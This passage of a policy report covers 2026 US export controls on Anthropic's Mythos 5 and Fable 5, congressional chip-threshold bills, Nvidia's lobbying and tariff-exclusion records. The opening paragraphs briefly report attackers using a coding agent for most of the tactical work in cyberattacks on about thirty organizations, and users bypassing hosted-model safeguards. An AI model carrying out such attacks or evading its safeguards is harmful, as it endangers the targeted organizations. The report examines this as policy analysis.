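Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making the problem look small, and its statement did not include the report it had reviewed. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, so there was no government account to compare with Anthropic's. Still, the general concern was reasonable. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about thirty organizations using the company's coding agent, which did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers used the model as customers and didn't need its weights, so 4E091 would not have stopped them even if BIS had enforced it.

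That case also shows a weakness in the reasoning behind the 2025 rule. BIS had not restricted API access, partly because a developer can put safeguards on a model it hosts. If users can bypass the safeguards, hosted access may be nearly as dangerous as having the weights, at least until the developer notices and cuts the user off.

#### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter. Under its main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026)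 reports that Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners.

The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so the version with more safeguards stayed unavailable while Mythos, the more dangerous one, returned. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, because Fable was meant for the public and the annex limited Mythos to chosen organizations. A limit on training compute could not distinguish between them on that basis, since two versions of the same model can have almost the same training compute.

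The second letter also recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models". Axios notes that the letter did not elaborate. The word "releases" could mean anything from sharing a schedule to asking permission before each launch. Asking permission would be a much larger concession than anything the published regulations require.

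Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after it imposed them. Lutnick posted the wording on X, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed since June 12, but he doesn't say what in the quoted passage. Anthropic might have fixed the flaw, officials might have decided it was minor, or the commitment might have satisfied them.

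### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

When a customer uses a model through an API, they send text to the developer's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers. Under the BIS advisory opinions on rented computing power, as Mayer Brown summarizes them, remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. On that view, a customer in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question has not received an export of Fable 5.

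The sentence Bloomberg quotes from the June 12 letter doesn't mention remote access. A company willing to risk prosecution could have argued that the letter covered only transfers of the models themselves, and kept its API running. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating API access as a controlled release, and Anthropic complied on the same understanding.

The letter relied on two legal provisions, and there are objections to both. The first, a section of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies, allows interim controls. But it applies to technologies that an interagency process has identified, and by statute that process must include public notice and comment. Mayer Brown's account of the letter mentions no such identification.

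The second provision is the EAR's "is informed" power for military-intelligence uses and users. It applies only to items already subject to the EAR, so it doesn't settle whether a hosted model is such an item or whether using one is an export. The power is also tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that use of the power "without precedent", but accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis.

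It is also unclear exactly what Commerce was controlling. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify which controlled items Mythos or Fable was required for. The 2025 rule had avoided this problem by giving model weights their own entry on the control list.

The government's best legal argument is probably narrower and concerns what the models produce. The control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exemption for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If a model gives a foreign user working attack code, that answer might be a controlled export even though the model is not. This would justify restricting certain answers, but it is hard to see how it could justify requiring a license for unrelated uses, such as help with a spreadsheet.

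As with rented chips, the unpassed Remote Access Security Act is evidence against the government's position, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that is merely disputed.

Members of Congress quickly noticed the change. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on June 18, called the action "a significant new application" of export-control powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. ECRA blocks most challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts sometimes hear a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers. After the directive was withdrawn on June 30, the government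 could also argue that there was no longer a restriction to lift.

BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule requires a license for the chips in a data center, which lets BIS restrict what foreign customers do there without claiming that the service itself is an export. The rule also removed the control on model weights without adding one on hosted models.

### A published number and a private order

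| | Entry 4E091 | June 2026 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 training operations | None; two named models |
| Access through an API | Unrestricted | License for every foreign person |
| Foreign staff at the developer | Exempt at US and allied companies | Covered until June 26 for Mythos 5 and June 30 for Fable 5 |
| Reason for the limit | Published, without test results | Legal grounds, without public evidence |
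| Exceptions | Published terms | Organizations listed in an annex |
| Enforcement | None | 18 days |

Under 4E091, a developer would have known before training whether a model would need a license, and it could have objected to the threshold in public comments. The June letter gave other developers nothing comparable. Anthropic warned that new releases would stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards. The government never stated a standard, so it is impossible to tell whether it meant to apply that one.

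On the other hand, a limit on training compute could not have addressed a newly discovered flaw, because finding a way around a model's safeguards doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. If officials really had evidence of a serious and immediate danger, they needed a tool that worked within hours, and a letter did. But the need for speed doesn't explain why they published no reason or standard during the next 18 days, when Anthropic already knew about the flaw and had switched the models off.

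Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could quickly publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have their own entry. Other developers could then see what level of capability would require a license.

The government may also be able to get similar results without an export control. On June 26, the day Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos, another AI developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement short-term. The announcement described a request rather than a license requirement, so outsiders had no threshold to examine and no one had a formal order to challenge in court.

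## Lobbying over chip thresholds written into law, 2025 to 2026

The executive branch set every American limit on AI chips from 2022 onward, and it could loosen any of them without Congress's approval. In 2025 and 2026 members of both parties tried to change that by writing chip limits into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Nvidia lobbied against these proposals in both years. Congressional leaders left the main proposal out of the final bill in December 2025, but a year later they agreed to include three proposals.

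### The GAIN AI Act

The 2025 proposal was mainly about who should get scarce chips first. In September, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, proposed requiring chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American companies before selling them to China and other "countries of concern", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The provision became known as the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored it.

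The act covered "advanced integrated circuits", including the chips that BIS already controlled under 3A090. According to Mondaq, a company applying for an export license would have had to certify that American customers had priority. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* adds that sellers would have had to fill outstanding American orders first and could not have offered foreign buyers better prices. The Senate voted 77 to 20 on October 9 to pass its defense bill, which included the act.

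Nvidia said the act would solve a problem that didn't exist, because it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. If that was true, the certification would have required little more than paperwork. But the Institute for Progress had argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, in which case the act might have stopped most sales to China. Nvidia's order books could have shown who was right, but outsiders couldn't see them. BIS later used a similar idea in its January 2026 rule, which requires sellers to certify that exports to China won't delay American orders.

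House and Senate leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill during final negotiations, which they hold in private. Bloomberg's Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove it. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, gives a similar account. The White House had its own reason to oppose the act, since President Trump announced that same month that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Nvidia may have persuaded the administration, or the administration may already have wanted the act removed.

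### The limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Ten days after Trump's H200 announcement, Representative Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 in January 2026. In April, Banks and Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which would require a license to send a "covered" chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company headquartered there. Commerce would have to notify Congress before approving a license, and would have to refuse every license for a faster "restricted" chip.

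A chip falls into a group if it meets any one of that group's tests:

| Test | Covered | Restricted | Restricted, if first marketed after January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 21,000 | 4,800 |
| TPP and performance density together | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 | 1,600 and 21 | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 | None | None |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | None | None |
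| Both bandwidths added (GB/s) | 1,700 | None | None |

Almost all of these numbers come from earlier limits. The TPP and density tests for covered chips come from the 2023 rule. The bandwidth limits are the same ones Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients in April 2025, after the private letters about the H20. This match gives the press report some support, although the bill's drafters may have copied the figures from it. The TPP limit of 21,000 comes from the January 2026 rule. The density limit of 21 is in neither rule and is slightly above the H200's 19.4. The bill doesn't give a reason for any of its numbers.

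Under these tests, Commerce could still approve the H200 and MI325X after notifying Congress, but not Nvidia's B200. The cutoff date would stop a manufacturer from designing a new chip to match the H200. The H20 has a slow processor that meets none of the TPP and density tests, so it is a covered chip only because of its fast memory. The tests for restricted chips don't include memory, so Nvidia could still get a license to sell a new chip with the same specifications, although this time Commerce would have to notify Congress first. Khawam therefore goes too far in concluding that future chips "cannot be designed around the rules".

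Like the 2023 rule, the bill makes an exception for chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", so a fast gaming card is outside both groups. BIS could keep controlling such a card under its own rules.

#### Notice to Congress

At least 30 days before approving a license, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed license and the analysis behind its decision. The committees would learn the buyer, the number of chips and the conditions, which is far more than they would get from the annual report that Congress required in 2025. The advance notice requirement would have covered all 21 approvals in the records that Mast released.

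Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, "directly or indirectly", and will not do so. It is hard to see how an official could honestly certify that about a large Chinese cloud company. Commerce would have to certify, too, that the sale won't hurt the American lead in total installed computing power. Read literally, this requirement rules out almost any sale, because each chip sent to China narrows the lead slightly. An administration that wanted to sell could read it more loosely, but the committees would then have the analysis they needed to object.

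Khawam argues that notices like these bring decisions into public view, as they do for arms sales. But the law on arms exports requires the government to publish the unclassified text of its notices, and the Senate bill does not. ECRA's confidentiality rule would still apply to the license information, so the public would see it only if a committee chose to release it.

#### Blocking a license

The House bill as introduced lets Congress block a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, accurately describes this as the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. However, Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which stopped a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

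The Senate text from April leaves out the joint resolution. Congress would still get its 30 days and could pass an ordinary law, but without the special procedures that speed up a vote.

Khawam explains that Congress influences arms sales mainly through an informal process. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale before it sends the formal notice, and it usually waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. The department isn't legally bound to wait, and in February 2025 it went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite an objection. For chips, the custom would have to develop under an administration that has supported selling them.

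#### Changing the numbers

The Senate bill freezes its limits until 24 months after Commerce gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". BIS could then change them by a notice in the Federal Register if four conditions are met:

- the change does not harm national security
- Commerce consults the committees at least 30 days in advance
- Commerce sends them an updated strategy
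- the interagency Operating Committee for Export Policy approves the change by majority vote

The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but Commerce would have to deny every license for a covered chip until two weeks after submitting it. The bill would also cancel existing licenses. An administration that wanted to allow H200 sales would therefore have a strong reason to finish the strategy quickly. But if it submitted the strategy after January 20, 2027, the limits would stay frozen beyond the end of Trump's term.

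The freeze mainly prevents BIS from loosening the limits. A chip is covered if it meets the bill's thresholds or if BIS lists it in 3A090, so BIS could still add chips to the first group by changing its own rules. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the speed of leading chips would rise about 2.6-fold in 24 months, so the limits would cover a growing share of the market. But BIS could eventually replace the metric, which it couldn't do with MTOPS under the 1998 act.

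The strategy must include an estimate of how many AI chips China can make. Such an estimate could support the "rolling technical threshold" that the chair of a House committee proposed in 2025, but the bill doesn't tie its limits to the estimate or require BIS to publish a reason for choosing a new number.

Reports disagree on how long the ban on the fastest chips would last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a reprinted Punchbowl News report, says senators shortened it from two years to 18 months in July. These accounts probably describe the same design. In the April text, the ban has no end date, but after 24 months BIS can change which chips it covers, and a later draft may have cut that wait to 18 months.

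### The Chip Security Act and the Match Act

The Chip Security Act deals with legally sold chips that buyers then smuggle. A 2025 draft posted by the House Rules Committee would have accepted regular inspections of a data center as well as tracking by software or hardware. According to Eastland, the 2026 version directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although cooperative customers are much easier to track than smugglers.

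The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, then impose American controls on foreign companies. Late changes replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get US permission. The act wouldn't restrict Nvidia's sales, but it could affect how long chip thresholds remain useful, because the thresholds deny China less as Chinese factories improve.

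### What Nvidia and AMD asked for in 2026

In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were asking the Trump administration to press Congress to remove the AI OVERWATCH provisions from the defense bill and change the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The companies reportedly wanted changes rather than a broad rollback of controls on China.

One of their arguments was that chip companies would struggle to implement parts of the legislation. This is plausible for the Chip Security Act, since the companies would have to build or operate a tracking system. The argument is weaker for the AI OVERWATCH Act, because anyone can apply most of its tests with a data sheet and Commerce has to prepare the notices. The companies could fairly object that the certifications might amount to an undeclared ban, but that objection is to the act's strictness rather than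 the difficulty of implementing it.

They also argued that overly broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster and that American companies would lose access to the market. Under the Senate bill, the strategy must determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make AI chips if it could buy American ones. So far it seems China would not. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200 when both were available. Khawam quotes a Chinese industry official, Wei Shaojun, who said in January 2026 that the country's determination to innovate independently would remain "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's chips.

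This evidence weakens the claim that selling more American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Restrictions may still affect Chinese chipmakers, because even if the government is committed to local production with or without them, a manufacturer can grow faster when its customers have nowhere else to buy.

Nvidia changed its public position before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company signaled it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries. At the hearing, Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States a year earlier. Huang didn't recall saying so, though Eastland reports that he told reporters this during a visit to the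 Capitol.

### The supporters' interests and arguments

Supporters of the bills also had money at stake. Khawam points out that American AI developers compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from American hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and would gain if its Chinese rivals had less, though Amodei may well be sincere. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

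The AI OVERWATCH Act would benefit American cloud companies more directly. Companies that qualify as "trusted United States persons" could send advanced chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. They would have to meet security standards and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. FDD Action's summary of the Senate bill presents this as a way to speed up exports to allies. It may do that, but it would also give large American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors that still had to apply for licenses.

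The argument about American customers is strongest while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, a sale to China no longer delays an American order, and the case for the bills rests on national security alone. Scarcity also doesn't explain why a ban would be based on processing speed, because making an older chip can use factory capacity that a newer one needs.

Some experts oppose setting any threshold. Khawam cites Chris McGuire, the critic of the H200 sales, who wants to end all exports of AI chips to China because he doubts that any permissive policy could be enforced. Khawam would rather let Congress review sales of even the fastest chips than ban them, because a ban written for today's conditions can outlast the reasons for it. The 1998 computer law supports his concern, since the House refused to repeal it in 2003, when ordinary desktop computers were already approaching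 its limits.

### How the bills reached the final defense package

The three bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate defense bill by July 2026. They therefore had substantial support in Congress before the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed. The scandal broke on October 29, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping supply restricted chips to China.

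Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them, according to his prepared testimony in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

The affair gave supporters an argument easier to explain than memory bandwidth. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that sponsors from both parties cited it when they asked leaders to keep the bills. At about the same time, though, Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the provisions. The White House, which had helped remove the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, had also added text on rented computing power to the AI OVERWATCH Act, but it hadn't endorsed the bills.

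Eastland reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include all three bills. Her sources said the bills had changed very little. Leaders had not yet released the final text, so the numbers in the defense bill may differ from those in the April bill. Both chambers still had to pass the package and send it to Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expected Trump to sign it because he wanted the military spending.

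### What lobbying disclosures contain

At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. The figure is Banks's own, and lobbying disclosures can't confirm it in that form. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists file public reports every quarter, which answer some questions about a campaign and leave out others:

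| Question | Answer in the quarterly report |
|---|---|
| How much did the company spend on lobbying? | A total, rounded to the nearest $10,000 |
| How much did it spend on one bill? | Not reported |
| Which bills did it lobby on? | Usually listed by name or number |
| Was it for or against them? | Not required |
| Who did the lobbying? | Names of its registered lobbyists |
| Whom did they contact? | The chamber or agency, but not the person |
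| When did they meet, and what did they ask for? | Not reported |

Even if Nvidia's reports for 2025 added up to $5 million, that total would cover all its lobbying, including on taxes and tariffs. Outside lobbying firms also report what Nvidia pays them, but Nvidia's own total should already include those payments, so adding the two would count them twice. The claim about dozens of lobbyists is easier to check because the reports list lobbyists by name.

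Lobbying disclosures may omit some of the most important contacts. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying doesn't have to register, which would normally exempt a chief executive. The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* describes frequent texts and phone calls between Huang and Trump. The quarterly totals also exclude political gifts. In her opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Warren listed a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration and a $25 million pledge toward a White House ballroom.

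The reports also leave out most campaigns aimed at the public. In January 2026 about a dozen conservative influencers criticized the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, using similar phrases, and two made the same typing error. Khawam cites reporting that linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Records for groups that support the bills are also incomplete, because these groups report their lobbying expenses but generally don't have to name their donors.

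### When a decision matches a company's request

Nvidia wanted the GAIN AI Act removed, but that alone doesn't prove that Nvidia caused its removal. Officials may already agree with a company, and lobbyists often help allies rather than persuade opponents. A company may also ask for something it already expects to get. The July 2025 reversal on the H20 is also hard to explain, because Huang's meeting with Trump coincided with trade talks with China.

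Most proposals in Congress fail. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years and found that the better-funded side had only a small advantage and that defenders of existing policy usually won. Nvidia was defending existing policy in 2025, so the GAIN AI Act might have failed without its campaign. In 2026, Nvidia also opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, but leaders agreed to include it after the White House had become involved in drafting it, which suggests that the company's money and access were not enough by themselves. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the White House's position from that of the elections and the scandal.

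Economists have found clearer evidence of influence where the government makes many similar decisions and records who objected. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2010) studied bills from 1999 to 2006 to suspend import tariffs on particular products. Congress was significantly less likely to grant a suspension if a competing American company objected, even when that company spent nothing on lobbying. Lobbying spending by supporters made a suspension more likely, and spending by opponents made it less likely. Chip thresholds are harder to study this way because they rarely change and most of the companies' requests are private.

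Meeting logs would help by showing who met whom, when and about what. The White House office that reviews regulations already publishes such a log for its meetings with outsiders about pending rules. A log can rule out some explanations, though it can't show what an official was thinking. For example, if the official had settled on a number before the company first asked for it, the company's request can't be the reason the official chose it.

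Dated drafts, together with the companies' written requests, would be better evidence. They might show that a phrase or number entered a bill just after a company proposed it, which is much less likely to be a coincidence than a general agreement on policy. For the AI OVERWATCH Act, they could show who asked senators to shorten the ban from two years to 18 months.

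## Tariff exclusions: what a public record of exceptions let auditors find

BIS has also run a program in which it published companies' requests for exceptions and its decisions on them. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on imported aluminum under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the law behind the later tariff on H200-class chips. He let Commerce exclude particular products, and BIS managed the requests. ECRA's confidentiality rule would have kept the same kind of papers secret if the companies had been applying for export licenses.

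### How a company got an exclusion

A US company that wanted to import a type of steel pipe without paying the tariff had to show that American producers didn't make enough of it or didn't make it well enough. It could also give a national security reason, but GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) found that Commerce had not decided any request on that ground. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) sets out the steps:

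| Step | Who acted | Time allowed | What BIS posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for errors | BIS and US customs | No limit | The request, if accepted |
| Objection | US metal producers | 30 days | The objection |
| Rebuttal | The company making the request | 7 days | The rebuttal |
| Reply to the rebuttal | The objecting producer | 7 days | The reply |
| Technical evaluation | International Trade Administration | 30 days | Nothing at first |
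| Decision | BIS | 30 days | A decision memorandum |

If no producer objected, BIS approved the request unless it saw a security concern or customs officers could not identify the product at the port. If a producer objected, the International Trade Administration (ITA), another Commerce agency, judged whether American companies could supply the product, and BIS generally accepted the ITA's recommendation. An exclusion usually lasted a year or until the company had imported the full approved quantity.

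### What anyone could count

Each request had its own number, so an outsider could put together the request, the objections and the decision. Langevin (2021), for example, traced the program through four periods of changing rules. The files also allowed a simple comparison of requests that BIS had decided by June 30, 2019:

| | Decided | Approved | Approval rate | Decided late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
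| No objection | 45,613 | 37,381 | 82% | 33% |
| One or more objections | 9,282 | 1,517 | 16% | 96% |

Commerce argued that the low approval rate for contested requests was a sign of success, because the tariffs were meant to send buyers to American producers. That defense is fair if the objecting producers could supply the metal, but the approval rates alone can't establish whether they could.

The overall approval rate was 71 percent, but that excludes 17,086 requests that BIS had rejected at screening. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 54 percent. In February 2019, BIS moved its check of tariff codes to the start of the process. It had previously posted a denial when a request had a wrong code, but now it emailed the company and usually published no decision. This change could raise the published approval rate even if BIS judged every request as before.

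GAO reported that by November 2019 companies had filed over 106,000 requests, and Commerce had rejected over 19,000 for incorrect or incomplete information. Commerce had missed its own deadlines for about three-quarters of its decisions and had a backlog of 28,000 requests. GAO faulted Commerce for not analyzing why so many companies made errors.

### What the inspector general found

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, could also see emails, calendars and working files. In October 2019, a year into its audit, the office sent the Commerce Secretary an early warning titled *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence*. The office had examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies, and found no official record of the subjects discussed at any of them.

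The office also found that BIS had reconsidered several approved requests because an objector asked it to, although the rules allowed no appeals. The office had no evidence that BIS then withdrew or changed any of them. In another case, BIS changed a screening criterion within days of hearing from an objector about it. The change was likely to make BIS reject more requests. Other companies apparently didn't know about the objector's message and had no chance to respond.

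The alert described an appearance of improper influence, and without notes of the meetings the auditors couldn't tell whether anyone had discussed a pending request. MLex's *Metal tariff exclusion report 'extremely troubling,' House Republican says* (2019) quotes Representative Jackie Walorski, an Indiana Republican, as saying the alert confirmed "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors", which is a stronger claim than the alert supports.

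The full audit followed in January 2021. The Office of Inspector General tested 115 contested requests, 100 chosen at random and 15 because ITA had consulted technical experts on them.

| Problem | Requests affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| ITA recorded no reason for finding enough US supply | 67 |
| The objector claimed confidential information but gave no public summary | 66 |
| ITA recommended denial without data on the objector's plant capacity | 41 |
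| ITA recommended denial despite contradictory evidence on production time | 37 |
| BIS changed a posted decision without documenting the change | 6 |

In three of these cases, a company submitted emails in which the objecting producer admitted it couldn't meet the specifications for a steel pipe. The producer then told Commerce that it could. ITA recommended denial and didn't record how it resolved the contradiction. In another case, ITA recommended denial although two of its experts had recommended approval, and officials couldn't explain why. A company that lost two requests for tinplate, the coated steel used in food cans, said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs while still testing whether the American product was good enough.

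ITA answered that staff recommendations are internal deliberation and that no law required it to record every change to them. The auditors pointed to Commerce's own policy on keeping records of important decisions. The auditors had the better argument, because the posted memorandum showed what each company claimed but not why officials believed one over another.

Commerce also objected to the sample. The auditors did not apply their percentages to all 9,282 contested requests because the cases differed so much. Still, the randomly selected cases alone gave nearly the same results, and the undocumented decisions were a problem whatever their exact share.

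### What Commerce changed

In November 2019 BIS told its employees to document and post all communications with interested companies about the merits of a request. ITA later agreed to explain its reasons in the recommendations that BIS would attach to its decisions. A December 2020 rule clarified how quickly an American producer had to be able to deliver. The inspector general didn't test whether officials followed the communications policy.

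The same year, Commerce created general exclusions that let some importers skip individual requests. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) found that the department's public guidance dated from June 2019 and didn't reflect the new procedures. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small proportion of the quantities BIS approved. As with the H200 licenses, the number of approvals was a poor guide to how much crossed the border. BIS had begun requiring companies to certify that they expected to import the full amount, but it hadn't checked whether this reduced unneeded requests.

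President Trump ended the metals exclusions in February 2025, and the White House presented them as loopholes that weakened the tariffs. Commerce stopped considering new requests on February 10, but individual exclusions already granted continued until they expired or the importer had brought in the full quantity allowed. That May, BIS opened a process for American producers to request tariffs on more products containing steel or aluminum. It posted these requests for comment, and in August it added 407 product categories at once.

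### The China exclusions and political donations

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) ran a separate exclusion program for the tariffs on Chinese goods that began in July 2018. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) reports that USTR received over 53,000 requests and denied most of them, usually because the company hadn't shown severe economic harm or hadn't shown that it could get the product only from China. USTR had written down only some of its procedures. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Transparency Needed if Section 301 Tariff Exclusion Process Resumes, Report Says* notes that reviewers handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently, and that one case file didn't explain the final decision.

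USTR also published the requests and outcomes, so economists could compare them with campaign finance records. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies with complete data, drawn from an initial 52,747. USTR approved 1,022 of the 7,015, or 14.6 percent.

For each company, the researchers added up donations to candidates from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and others connected to the company. They used donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so a company couldn't have made them to win an exclusion. They estimated how the chance of approval varied with donations and lobbying relative to the company's assets, holding constant its size, profitability, industry and broad product category.

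| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 percentage points |

For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which the paper treats as typical, one standard deviation is about $44,000 in donations to Republicans or $13,000 to Democrats. The effects are large compared with the average approval rate of 14.6 percent. The positive and negative effects partly cancel out, and the researchers estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals.

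The donation results held up when the researchers excluded industries that favor Republicans and states with two long-serving Republican senators. The lobbying result was weaker and was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same state.

One of the paper's other results conflicts with its own averages, which should make readers cautious about the model. The paper estimates that products covered by "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan, were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and explains that USTR almost never approved them. But in the averages, these products made up 62 percent of approved applications and 35 percent of rejected ones. By those figures, USTR approved about 23 percent of applications for products in the plan and 9 percent of the others. The donation results also appear in a simpler model without this variable, so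 they don't depend on it.

The paper's estimate of what exclusions were worth also looks too high. It uses stock price movements to value the approvals in the sample at about $57 billion. GAO estimated that all importers had avoided about $14 billion in tariffs through exclusions by the end of 2020, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. Investors may have expected exclusions to be renewed, but that is a large gap for renewals to explain.

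#### What the correlation can show

Fotak and colleagues interpret the results as strong evidence that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. Their best evidence is the negative effect of Democratic donations. If political contacts only helped companies explain their cases better, knowing Democrats shouldn't have hurt them.

Other explanations remain possible. Companies that donate to Republicans may differ from those that donate to Democrats in what they import or how well they prepare an application. The model's product categories are broad enough to group very different machines. An exclusion also covered every importer of the product, so a favor to one company could help a competitor that supported the other party.

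Records like these can show a pattern across thousands of decisions, but not which approvals were favors or whether a particular official knew about a donation. To find that out, an auditor would need the case files and communications. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe every political connection and that their data cover one administration. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, they say they are collecting data on the relatively few exclusions decided under President Biden.

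They also tested 14,671 metals requests and found no link to donations or lobbying, which they attribute to better oversight and transparency. Publication alone can't explain the difference, because both programs published requests and decisions. The metals program also had an inspector general and let competitors object. Another possible reason is that Commerce approved almost 89 percent of the metals requests in this sample (two-thirds in GAO's count), which would make favoritism harder to detect. Finding no link to donations doesn't clear the metals program, because the undocumented meetings that worried the inspector general took place there.

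A similar study of the H200 licenses would not work because Mast's records contain 54 applications and only one formal rejection, far too few to separate the effect of a donation from the effects of other factors.

### British data on export licenses

The United Kingdom publishes regular figures on its strategic export licenses, which cover military goods and civilian items with military uses. The figures give much less detail than the tariff files but far more than BIS routinely releases about individual licensing decisions.

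| Information | In the British figures? |
|---|---|
| Destination country | Yes |
| Type of goods and control-list entry | Yes |
| Licenses issued, refused and revoked | Yes |
| Value | Yes for standard licenses, but not for open licenses, which allow repeated shipments |
| Reason for a refusal | Only the official criterion that the application failed |
| Names of the exporter and buyer | No |
| Whether the goods were shipped | No |

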